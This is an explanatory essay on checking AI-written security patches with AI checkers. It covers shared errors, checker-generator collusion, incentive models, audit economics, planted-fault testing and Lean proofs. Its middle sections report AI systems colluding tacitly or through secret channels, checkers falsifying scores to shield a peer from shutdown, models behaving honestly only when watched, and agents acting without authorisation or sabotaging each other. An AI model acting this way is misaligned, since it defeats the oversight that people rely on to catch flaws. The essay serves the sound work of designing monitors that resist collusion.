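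Two language models trained on much of the same text offer no such guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini suggest the more easily applied principle of making each layer of defence strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. When the generator is a language model, this favours a checker that works in a different way over another model that reads the same code. Running an exploit against the plexus-utils patch gives the right result even if every available model rates the patch as safe. But a fuzzer will not detect that a patched image library produces the wrong colours, while a model with information about how the picture should look might.

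## Collusion between the checker and the generator

A checker can find a hole in a patch and approve the patch anyway. Suppose a checker reads the 2016 plexus-utils patch, detects that files can still reach a neighbouring folder, and approves the patch without reporting this. The false acceptance looks the same as one caused by a shared error, but switching to a more capable model may not help, because this checker had already found the hole.

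### Why a checker might stay silent

The generator and the checker can collude explicitly, by communicating and agreeing that the checker will overlook certain faults, usually in return for something. Somebody could in principle find the messages they exchanged.

Two systems can cooperate tacitly, without exchanging messages or planning to. If they regularly check each other's patches, each may learn that reporting a fault gets its own faults reported next time, and both may stop reporting. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, describes experiments in which agents began to communicate covertly without being given an incentive to, and even when their instructions forbade it. The survey suggests that agents need not intend to deceive, because training can favour secret cooperation whenever it helps them do better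 at their joint task.

A lenient checker lets a fault pass without getting anything in return. It may do so because training has made it agreeable or because rejection would have bad consequences for the generator. The generator may have no information about this. Leniency is not strictly collusion, since the two systems do not act together, but it leaves anyone who relies on the check just as exposed.

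In all these cases the checker would give a different verdict if its incentives or its relationship with the generator changed. A checker that shares the generator's error mistakenly judges the patch safe, so it would also pass the same patch from a stranger, and a larger reward for finding faults would not change its verdict unless it led to a better search. Submitting one patch under several authors' names is therefore an easy way to look for favouritism. The test can miss some favouritism, because a model may recognise its own style without a name.

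A checker can also start with the right verdict and change it to a wrong one. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, paired seven models on three language tasks and showed each one the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed. The models often abandoned their own judgement. Neither a model's size nor its certainty when working alone reliably predicted whether it would do so. The checker's error in such cases comes from contact with the generator, but it isn't collusion, because the checker judges the wrong answer to be correct. It would make sense to have the checker record a verdict before it sees the generator's explanation.

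### When reporting a fault pays

Suppose the checker has found a fault and cares only about its own gains and losses. Reporting earns it a reward, r. Silence brings it a benefit, b, such as a favour from the generator. But there is a probability q that somebody later discovers the silence, and the checker then loses L. Silence is therefore worth b − qL on average, and reporting is the better choice when

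r + qL > b

If r = 1, b = 3 and L = 10, the condition is 1 + 10q > 3, so reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. At 10%, silence has an expected value of 3 − 1 = 2, twice the reward for reporting. At 30%, its expected value is 3 − 3 = 0.

Whoever sets up the check can change any of the four quantities. Doubling either the reward or the penalty would lower the threshold from 20% to 10%. Reducing the benefit of silence below 1 would make reporting worthwhile even if nobody ever looked.

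The chance of discovery is usually smaller than the share of verdicts that people recheck, because a recheck can also miss the fault. If rechecks find half of the faults, people must recheck more than 40% of the verdicts to get q above 20%. Raising the penalty takes less work than rechecking more verdicts, but it leads to more false alarms. The inequality assumes that the checker is sure about the fault. When the checker is unsure, a heavy penalty for every missed fault gives it reason to report anything doubtful.

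A language model may not weigh gains and losses in this way. If its training is over and nothing that happens to it later affects its behaviour, a penalty cannot deter it. The inequality is then more useful for working out whether the scoring during training rewards reports or silence.

### How repeated dealings sustain silence

The benefit of silence need not be a payment. It can simply be the other system's silence in future rounds.

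Suppose two systems check each other's work in every round, and each always has a fault for the other to find. A system gains 1 point for reporting a fault and loses 3 points when its own fault is reported. In a single round, each system scores higher by reporting, whatever the other does. But if both report, each scores 1 − 3 = −2, while each would score 0 if neither reported.

Now suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each system stays silent until the other reports a fault, after which it always reports. As before, people discover a given silence with probability q, and it then costs the silent checker 10 points. Compared with reporting every time, staying silent costs a system 1 + 10q in every round, because it gives up the reward and risks the penalty. From the second round on, it saves the 3 points that the other's reports would have cost. Since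 each saving arrives one round later, and only if there is another round, reporting pays when

1 + 10q > 3δ

This is the earlier inequality with b = 3δ.

| Chance of another round | What silence brings | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None |
| 50% | 1.5 | More than 5% |
| 90% | 2.7 | More than 17% |
| Almost 100% | Almost 3 | About 20% |

Without audits, two systems can keep choosing not to report each other if the chance of another round is at least one third. They don't need to communicate, but each must be able to tell who its partner is and whether that partner reported it. Pairing systems at random and hiding their identities removes this information. Erasing each system's memory of earlier rounds also removes it, but a system may still stay silent if training has taught it to.

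### Supervisors who side with the supervised

Economists studied this problem long before AI checkers existed. Jean Tirole modelled a three-level hierarchy in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). A principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to report on it. In one of his examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample and counts the faulty ones, and the principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

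If the principal can observe every payment, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed salary that doesn't depend on the report. The engineer then has no reason to lie, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the report.

This stops working if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A favourable report earns the worker more money and costs the engineer nothing, so the two can share the gain. In the inequality, a fixed salary with no rechecks makes both r and qL zero, so any favour is enough to keep the engineer silent. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the engineer is useless and the principal would do better not to hire one. The engineer becomes useful again if the principal can observe a result that depends on quality and tie the engineer's pay to it. For a patch, that result might be whether anyone exploits the program later.

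Tirole notes that the hidden rewards are seldom money, which would be too easy to detect. Workers can reward a foreman by not causing trouble on the shop floor, and defence contractors can hire the officials who dealt with them. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers. Tirole acknowledges that much of this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that supervisors can become allies of the people they supervise without anyone offering a bribe.

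Tirole's model also gives a reason to keep working relationships short. A long relationship lets a supervisor learn more about the agent, but it also gives them more time to trade favours. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations move managers around and hire outside consultants, and why academic journals keep referees anonymous. A team that uses an AI checker faces a similar trade-off, because a checker that starts afresh every time can't develop a collusive relationship with the generator but also can't learn the history of the code.

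Bac and Kucuksenel's later paper *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) refines the model by distinguishing an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from a payment to stop looking. A checker that has stopped looking is hard to tell apart from one that shares the generator's error, because in both cases the checker hasn't found the hole in the patch. Records of the tests it ran would reveal more than its verdict.

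Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, shows that in a simplified three-level model, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information (roughly, evidence that can be verified). A working exploit is hard information, unlike a model's opinion that a patch looks safe. This is another reason to ask a checker for exploits and test records, although it can still withhold an exploit it finds.

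### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that better incentives can make lenient checkers honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

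Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and about half of them, picked at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
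4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Plants under the new rules also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had the highest readings.

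Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the difference did not arise just because the firms that signed up were more honest.

Each part of the reform affects the inequality. Random assignment and central payment removed most of what an auditor could gain from leniency, since a plant could no longer reward a good result with more business. The repeat readings raised the chance of discovery. Higher fees gave auditors more to lose, and the bonus paid them for accuracy. But the plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for instance, an auditor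 could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

A company that chooses the model judge for its own AI-written patches is much like a Gujarat factory. A model doesn't lose customers by rejecting patches, but the company can try several judges and prompts and keep the combination that passes the most. This produces a lenient checker even if no model has an incentive to be lenient. Having someone else choose the judge would remove this temptation. The judge's verdicts are harder to recheck than the Gujarat audits, because the colleges there could measure emissions again with the same equipment, while no instrument measures whether a patch is safe.

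### Whether rival AIs would expose each other

Writers on the future of AI disagree about whether such incentives would still work on systems much more capable than their overseers. David Brin, a science fiction novelist and physicist, is the most optimistic. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition has ever restrained powerful people, by setting lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He would make AI systems compete too, rewarding them, perhaps with memory or processing power, for reporting each other's bad behaviour. He thinks this might still work after human regulators could no longer keep up, because the watchers would be as clever as the systems they watched.

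Brin's plan requires AI systems to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware, so that others could hold it responsible. He leaves open how anyone would judge an accusation. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026), he concedes that AI systems could easily divide themselves into units but might find it hard to keep those units competing sincerely.

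Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, makes a narrower claim. He is concerned with systems that answer questions, and he argues that their designers can make collusion very difficult, even if the systems are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. He lists conditions that matter:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
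| It works even when some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ, and some have opposing roles |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through a few set channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| They all know about these circumstances | They lack this knowledge |

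Drexler observes that good engineering often means choosing the right-hand column anyway. A designer who wants reliable answers will use several different systems to propose them and others to criticise them, and will use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems.

As with shared errors, extra critics add little if they all behave alike, and Drexler accepts that copies may have to count as a single source of information.

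Adding systems can help the colluders if they don't need every system to take part. A plot that needs only half of the participants is safer for the plotters when they have a larger group to recruit from, which is one reason dictators keep their inner circles small. Extra critics make collusion harder only if people will act on a single critic's report.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejected the argument in an online exchange with Drexler in 2022. He thinks it is hubris to expect twenty systems much smarter than people to betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. Each system only has to predict that enough of the others will cooperate if it does, even if they dislike each other or want different things. He thinks people could not join such a pact because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could, they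 could bargain with a single AI and would not need its rivals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the same position in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a few children who govern a city of sociopaths and keep a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares also see a dilemma in choosing monitors, which must be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not so clever that they might turn against people themselves. They add that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages, which makes it harder to rely on limiting their communication.

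The treasure chest is a strong objection to Brin, because his rewards work only while people control them. It is weaker against Drexler, who relies on what the systems can know and do, and hardly on what they want. Drexler's argument assumes that designers can keep the systems separate and different, and will accept the limits on memory and communication. Yudkowsky's assumes that the systems have goals of their own, can recognise each other's willingness to cooperate, and can act on it before anyone stops them.

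Drexler also claims only that some safe arrangement exists, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He asks his critics for something close to a theorem that every arrangement fails. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would find a formal proof. He granted that weaker systems might be kept from cooperating, but doubted they could achieve enough before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help build strong defences in advance, partly by running realistic attack-and-defence exercises.

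Most security checks today have one generator and one checker, the arrangement Drexler's argument supports least. One commenter found the argument convincing for large groups but expected very capable systems to collude in an unconstrained two-player game, such as a debate.

### When opposed goals are opposed enough

One reply to Yudkowsky is to give some systems the goal of defeating the others. He accepted that if two AIs had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. But he thought nobody could control an AI's goals that precisely with current training methods.

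Another participant argued that this precision was unnecessary because two AIs with different plans for the whole world are already enemies, since only one of them can carry out its plan. Yudkowsky endorsed another commenter's answer, which depends on how each AI values an outcome in which neither wins.

A constant-sum game works like a zero-sum one, so nothing can benefit both players. Suppose A and B are two AIs under human control. They could expose each other, which leaves people in charge, or overthrow them together and toss a coin for the prize:

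| Outcome | Constant-sum game: A, B | Each just wants the prize: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the prize | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| B gets the prize | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| People stay in charge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Coin toss, on average | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the constant-sum game, A gains nothing from the coin toss, because it dislikes B's victory exactly as much as it would enjoy its own. In the other game, A doesn't care who wins if it loses, so it prefers a 50% chance at the prize to none. Both AIs in this game therefore prefer to cooperate against people, even though each would rather have the prize to itself.

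The commenter who had called the AIs enemies replied that any such alliance would be temporary, and that an AI whose goals partly matched people's might side with people instead. The temporary nature of an alliance is the less reassuring point, since it may still last long enough to defeat a check. The possibility of an AI siding with people reveals a gap in Yudkowsky's argument if people have something to offer and can make a credible deal.

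Scoring that looks competitive can still allow the same kind of deal, as with the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula, availability × security × evaluation. Suppose two systems can each break into the other's fully available program, and no other rival attacks either one. If both attack, each scores 1 × 1 × (1 + 1/6) × 100 = 117. If neither attacks, each scores 200. If only one attacks, it scores 233 and the other scores 100.

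Attacking is therefore the better choice in a single round, but over 96 rounds two systems could have gained on the other five by not attacking each other. This calculation is based only on the rules and is not evidence that any team did this. Under Kenton and colleagues' training rule, the critic and the generator could not both gain in this way, because the critic received exactly the share of votes that the generator lost.

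Even a constant-sum score doesn't guarantee that two systems will be rivals if either has goals besides the score. The designers in *Colossus* similarly were wrong to assume that two machines built for opposing governments would remain enemies.

### What current models do

Experiments on current models have found leniency more often than bargaining. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication of a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues, tested whether a model would protect another AI agent from being shut down. In one scenario, the checker scored 20 of the other agent's outputs, knowing that the agent would be shut down if it failed. An honest score would have been a fail. The checker also had a record of how well the two had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

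Across five models, checkers favoured the other agent in their assessments, and did so more when the two had worked well together. A replication found rates within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The replicators conclude that their samples confirm the direction of the effect but not its size.

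They also ran a control that the original experiments lacked, keeping the history the same but replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. In the four models they tested, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly depending on whether the colleague was a human or an AI. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits these results better than loyalty to other AIs, although the experiment did not establish a cause.

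The models' written reasoning suggests that these were not shared errors. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification. Another model classified the reasoning, so this figure is somewhat uncertain. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models in simulated markets, also cautions that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what produced its action.

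Training did not remove the behaviour from OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that the replicators tested at three successive stages. The rates of four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Over these stages, the rate at which the model moved the other agent's files to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate at which it behaved honestly only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A test that measured only how often the model moved files would have shown a large improvement.

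Rejecting a patch rarely has consequences as drastic as a shutdown, so checkers may well be less lenient in ordinary code review. A team can reduce the risk further by not telling the checker who wrote the patch or what will happen if the patch fails.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much consideration five models showed for other models in seven settings, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 showed the most consideration overall, and it showed more when helping required it to give up less. Such consideration could make cooperation smoother, but Cassel and colleagues warn that it could also make misaligned agents, whose aims conflict with those of the people they work for, more likely to cooperate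 with each other.

Models can also collude explicitly when they have the means. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, in which two of the players had agreed to use a secret communication channel. The pair exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, and openly described themselves as an alliance against the other players. Because these two had already agreed to collude, the games don't show how often models would agree, or whether a checker would accept such an offer from a generator.

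AI agents have also cooperated to break rules outside experiments designed to look for such behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, the agents had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help each other. Cassel and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the agents acted out of concern for one another.

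A reward for reporting faults has less effect on an agent that will give up its own reward to benefit others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, documented agents that sacrificed their own chance of completing a task to benefit their group. The inequality does not cover such an agent, because it assumes that the checker values only its own gains.

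Other agents have fought each other without encouragement. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. None initially knew about the others. Within four hours of noticing each other, they concluded that the others were sabotaging them and began to fight, even shutting down each other's processes. Incompatible tasks can therefore be enough to make current models fight each other. But these agents had nothing to gain by uniting against the people in charge, so the experiment does not test Yudkowsky's prediction about systems that would gain from doing so.

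## When a second system is worth adding, and how to measure it

A checker that neither shares the generator's errors nor colludes with it can still cost more than it saves, because each check costs money and each false alarm takes someone time to investigate.

### Weighing savings against false alarms

Suppose a share d of the patches that reach the checker are faulty, and the checker catches a share c of those. Each fault it catches would otherwise have done harm H. The checker also rejects a share f of the good patches, and each of these false alarms costs A. Every check costs K, whatever the result. The checker pays for itself when

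d·c·H > (1 − d)·f·A + K

Take a fault rate of 2%, harm of $10,000 per fault, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and costs of $500 per false alarm and $5 per check. The right-hand side is 0.98 × 0.05 × 500 + 5 = $29.50 per patch. A checker that catches half of the faults saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = $100 per patch, so it is well worth having. One that catches 10% saves $20 and loses $9.50. The break-even point is just under 15%. (Handling a real fault also takes somebody's time, so H should be the harm minus that cost.)

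False alarms account for $24.50 of the $29.50. Making the check free would lower the break-even point only to about 12%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would lower it to 5%. Cheaper checks still help if they remain accurate. In *VulnAgent-R2* (2026), running the full check on about 22% of cases instead of all of them cut the average amount of text processed by 38%. F1, a score that reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, fell only from 0.388 to 0.385.

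A better generator makes the checker harder to justify. If only 0.2% of patches are faulty, a checker that catches half of them saves $10 per patch but costs about $30. If a single fault could do $1 million in harm, though, catching even 10% of the faulty patches would save $200 per patch. The result depends heavily on H, which is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of alarms grows. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security reports, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026, citing a volume of AI-assisted reports that overwhelmed the people sorting them. At that point, false alarms take up reviewers' time and also leave real reports unread. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends tracking the cost per accepted fix, which includes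 this waste, as well as the cost per reported candidate.

The easiest mistake is to measure c on all faults instead of only those the generator's own tests miss. Suppose a generator writes 100 faulty patches and its tests catch 80. The checker catches 70 of those 80, and 2 of the other 20. Its score on all 100 is 72%, but the team would have caught the 80 anyway, so c is 2 out of 20, or 10%, and at the prices above the checker loses money. Likewise, d must be the fault rate among the patches left after the generator's tests. A checker whose errors overlap heavily with the generator's will have a low c, even if it does well on faults in general.

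### Measuring the checker with planted faults

Ordinary use doesn't reveal c, because nobody has a list of the faults that the checker missed. A team can make such a list by planting seeded faults:

1. Collect patches that people have examined closely and believe to be correct.
2. Put one fault into each of some of them and record it.
3. Run the generator's usual tests and discard every patch whose fault they catch.
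4. Mix the remaining faulty patches with untouched ones and give them all to the checker, with nothing to show which are which.
5. Count the share of planted faults that the checker catches, which estimates c, and the share of untouched patches that it rejects, which estimates f.

If 40 planted faults survive step 3 and the checker catches 28, the estimate of c is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. The whole interval is far above the 15% needed to break even, so 40 faults are enough. If the checker caught only eight, the interval would run from about 10% to 35%, which includes 15%, so the team would need to plant more faults.

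Step 5 counts both rates because either alone can mislead. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested models on vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. A quarter of the models flagged both versions in more than 80% of pairs. Such a model seems to catch at least 80% of flaws, but in the example, a false-alarm rate of 80% would cost $392 per patch, while catching every fault would save only $200. The model's false-alarm rate on ordinary good code would probably be lower, since a repaired function closely resembles a vulnerable one.

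A team also needs a rule for missing verdicts. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict on 19.3% of samples when its output was limited to 1,024 tokens (the fragments in which models write text), but on only 0.6% when the limit was 4,096. If a team counted a missing verdict as a pass, its results would reflect the length limit as much as the model.

Planting one fault at a time is better because models tend to stop after finding a few. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 91% of flaws in C files with one flaw each, but 39% in files with nine. Song's test of a model reviewing its own work averaged five planted errors per item, so it may understate how well the reviewer would do when errors are rarer.

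Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. People often plant a fault by making a small change to sound code, such as deleting a check, and the surrounding code still shows what is missing. By contrast, the faulty path comparison in the 2016 plexus-utils patch looked complete and was consistent with the code around it. The programmer, and perhaps a reviewer, will also have already removed many of the natural faults that are easy to find. If a model plants the faults, it can plant only those it can come up with, and a related model may be good at finding them.

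If a checker catches 70% of planted faults but only 10% of natural ones, a test on planted faults will make it look worth adding even though it loses money. Testing on real flaws from the past reduces this risk, provided the fixes were not in the model's training data. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) used historical flaws to study logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, usually without crashing. It compared four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. A team can also record every fault found after the checker has passed a patch, which takes longer but shows which real faults the checker missed.

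### Estimating what two checkers both missed

With two checkers, a team can estimate how many faults remain without planting any. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in the next catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), the method's use in software inspection goes back to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

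Suppose one checker finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The checker with 30 has found 24 of the other's 40, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all faults, then its 30 faults are 60% of the total, which must be 50:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the checkers have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different faults, which leaves an estimated four that neither has found. Chapman's correction, which is common for small samples, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, giving an estimated total of 49.8 faults.

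The estimate depends on the two checkers finding faults independently, which language models seldom do. Suppose the program actually has 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 so hard that neither checker can find them. On the easy ones, the checkers work independently and find 80% and 60%, so they again report 40 and 30 faults, with 24 in common. The estimated total is still 50, which implies that four faults remain to be found, but the actual number is 54.

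The checkers find 40% and 30% of all 100 faults. Independent searches at those rates would have only 12 faults in common, but the shared blind spot doubles the overlap to 24, which halves the estimated total. This is another example of Eckhardt and Lee's variance in difficulty, and it can't be detected from the three counts.

Other problems push the estimate up. If the checker that found 30 real faults also reported six imaginary ones, its count would be 36 and the estimated total would be 60. The estimate also rises when the checkers search for different things, because they will have few findings in common. A team should therefore confirm the findings before counting them and give both checkers the same task. It can then treat the result as a rough minimum, so an estimate of 30 remaining faults is a good reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of four is a poor reason to stop.

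Researchers have begun to use the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete records of what agents did. The paper also cites VSAT, which estimates the completeness of language models' security audits of web applications.

### Other ways to spend the money

Each added checker has fewer faults left to find. In the first example, a checker that catches half of the faults leaves a fault rate of about 1.1% among the patches it passes. A second checker with the same costs must then catch 28% of the remaining faults to pay for itself, compared with 15% for the first. Instead of adding another checker, the team could run the first model again, buy a different kind of tool, or pay people to examine disagreements.

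These options are hard to compare fairly because the larger arrangement often gets a larger budget, as it did when Jain, Hartmann and Li compared three attackers with one. *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) also compared different numbers of agents and warns that their budgets were unequal. Even the same amount of text can cost more from one model than from another. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives each of seven combinations of model and agent 3 million output tokens per search. That much output would cost $6 from GPT-5 mini and $45 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at prices listed in *The History Is the Detector* (2026).

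*The History Is the Detector* supports running a cheap model several times, at least for one narrow task. Models judged 8,115 candidate flaws in Pillow, a Python image library. One run cost $161 with GPT-5 mini and $330 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini covered 97–99% of what each stronger model found, and the paper concludes that several small-model runs cover more findings than one run of a top model for the same budget. But the ten runs would have cost about $1,600, so the 97–99% figure doesn't compare the models at equal cost.

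More runs can also bring more false alarms. If a team runs a checker ten times and rejects a patch whenever any run objects, a false-alarm rate of 5% per run could rise to 40%. At the earlier prices, this would cost about $247 per patch, more than the $200 that catching every fault would save. Real runs will often repeat the same false alarms, so the true rate should be lower. But a team that adds runs still needs to measure f again as well as c.

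Changing the procedure may help more than adding votes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared voting, using up to 64 judgements per solution, to a method in which a model proposes specific errors and then tests whether each one is real. When both methods were held to the same limit on one kind of mistake, the error-proposing method did at least as well as voting on the other kind at every token budget shown. The comparison may somewhat favour the error-proposing method, because the researchers took the best observed setting at each budget and that method had more settings to choose from.

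Buying a model from another developer is reasonable if it is accurate and cheap, but the benefit of adding models can shrink quickly. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a more extreme case, in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the claim, unanimously endorsed a report of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decode messages by sending altered copies and watching how the program reacted. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

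Where a practical test is possible, it is usually the better choice. In a small trial in *Beyond QASecClaw*, an ordinary program that used no model cleared all 12 harmless warnings and none of the 12 real defects. These were development cases, which may have suited the program unusually well. A practical test also needs a result that a program can recognise.

People are the most expensive checkers, so it matters which patches they read. Of 1,000 patches in the first example, 20 are faulty, and a checker that catches half of them flags 10 faulty patches and 49 good ones. If each review costs $500:

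| Patches that people review | Reviews | Faults among them | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 1,000 | 20 | $25,000 |
| Only those the checker flags | 59 | 10 | $2,950 |
| Only those the checker passes | 941 | 10 | About $47,000 |

If the goal is just to find faults, only the flagged patches are worth reviewing. But people still need to read a small random sample of the unflagged ones, because that is the most direct way to measure how often the generator and the checker are both wrong. The table assumes that reviewers always reach the right verdict, which is optimistic, as the PatchDiff audit showed.

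### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof assistant is a checker that almost never wrongly accepts anything. Lean, the best known, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. An AI can write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

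Repeated tries can eventually get a wrong answer past a fallible model judge, but not past a correct kernel. False alarms also create little work for people, because the AI has to fill in the missing step. The kernel could contain a bug, so developers have written independent ones. Lean (2026) lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean's own language. This is N-version programming again, applied to a program small enough to examine closely.

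In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used Lean in this way when their models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis held that any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

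Lean checks that the proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but someone still has to check that this is the intended theorem. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes this point about AI-written proofs in general. OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with that bound. He also calculated that, for any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm does no better than trying every setting, so the theorem, though true, won't speed up any actual computation.

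AI models compared the Lean version of Anthropic's proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's notes: "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Lean's kernel checked the proof itself, so nobody had to trust a model about that, but the comparison still relied on models that could share errors. Anthropic kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could check it.

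A program can compare statements if a trusted formal version already exists. Lean's Comparator tool works like this:

1. Somebody writes the theorem in one file and leaves the proof blank.
2. The AI writes its proof in another file.
3. Comparator checks that the AI has proved the same theorem, using only the axioms (starting assumptions) on a permitted list.
4. The kernel checks the proof, and the user can have an independent kernel check it too.

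When Anthropic's agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that their theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Software rarely has a standard statement to compare with, so somebody must first decide what "secure" means for a particular program.

In the largest application to security so far, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs start from 239 places where existing fuzz tests feed in data, and rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A fuzzer can only sample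 those inputs, so the proofs give a far stronger guarantee than any amount of fuzzing, but they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. They also don't cover flaws that cause no crash, such as writing a file to the wrong folder.

A theorem can be worded so that it does not cover the inputs an attacker would use. An AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem that Lean's developers present covers only files made by the library's own compressor, not the malformed files an attacker would send.

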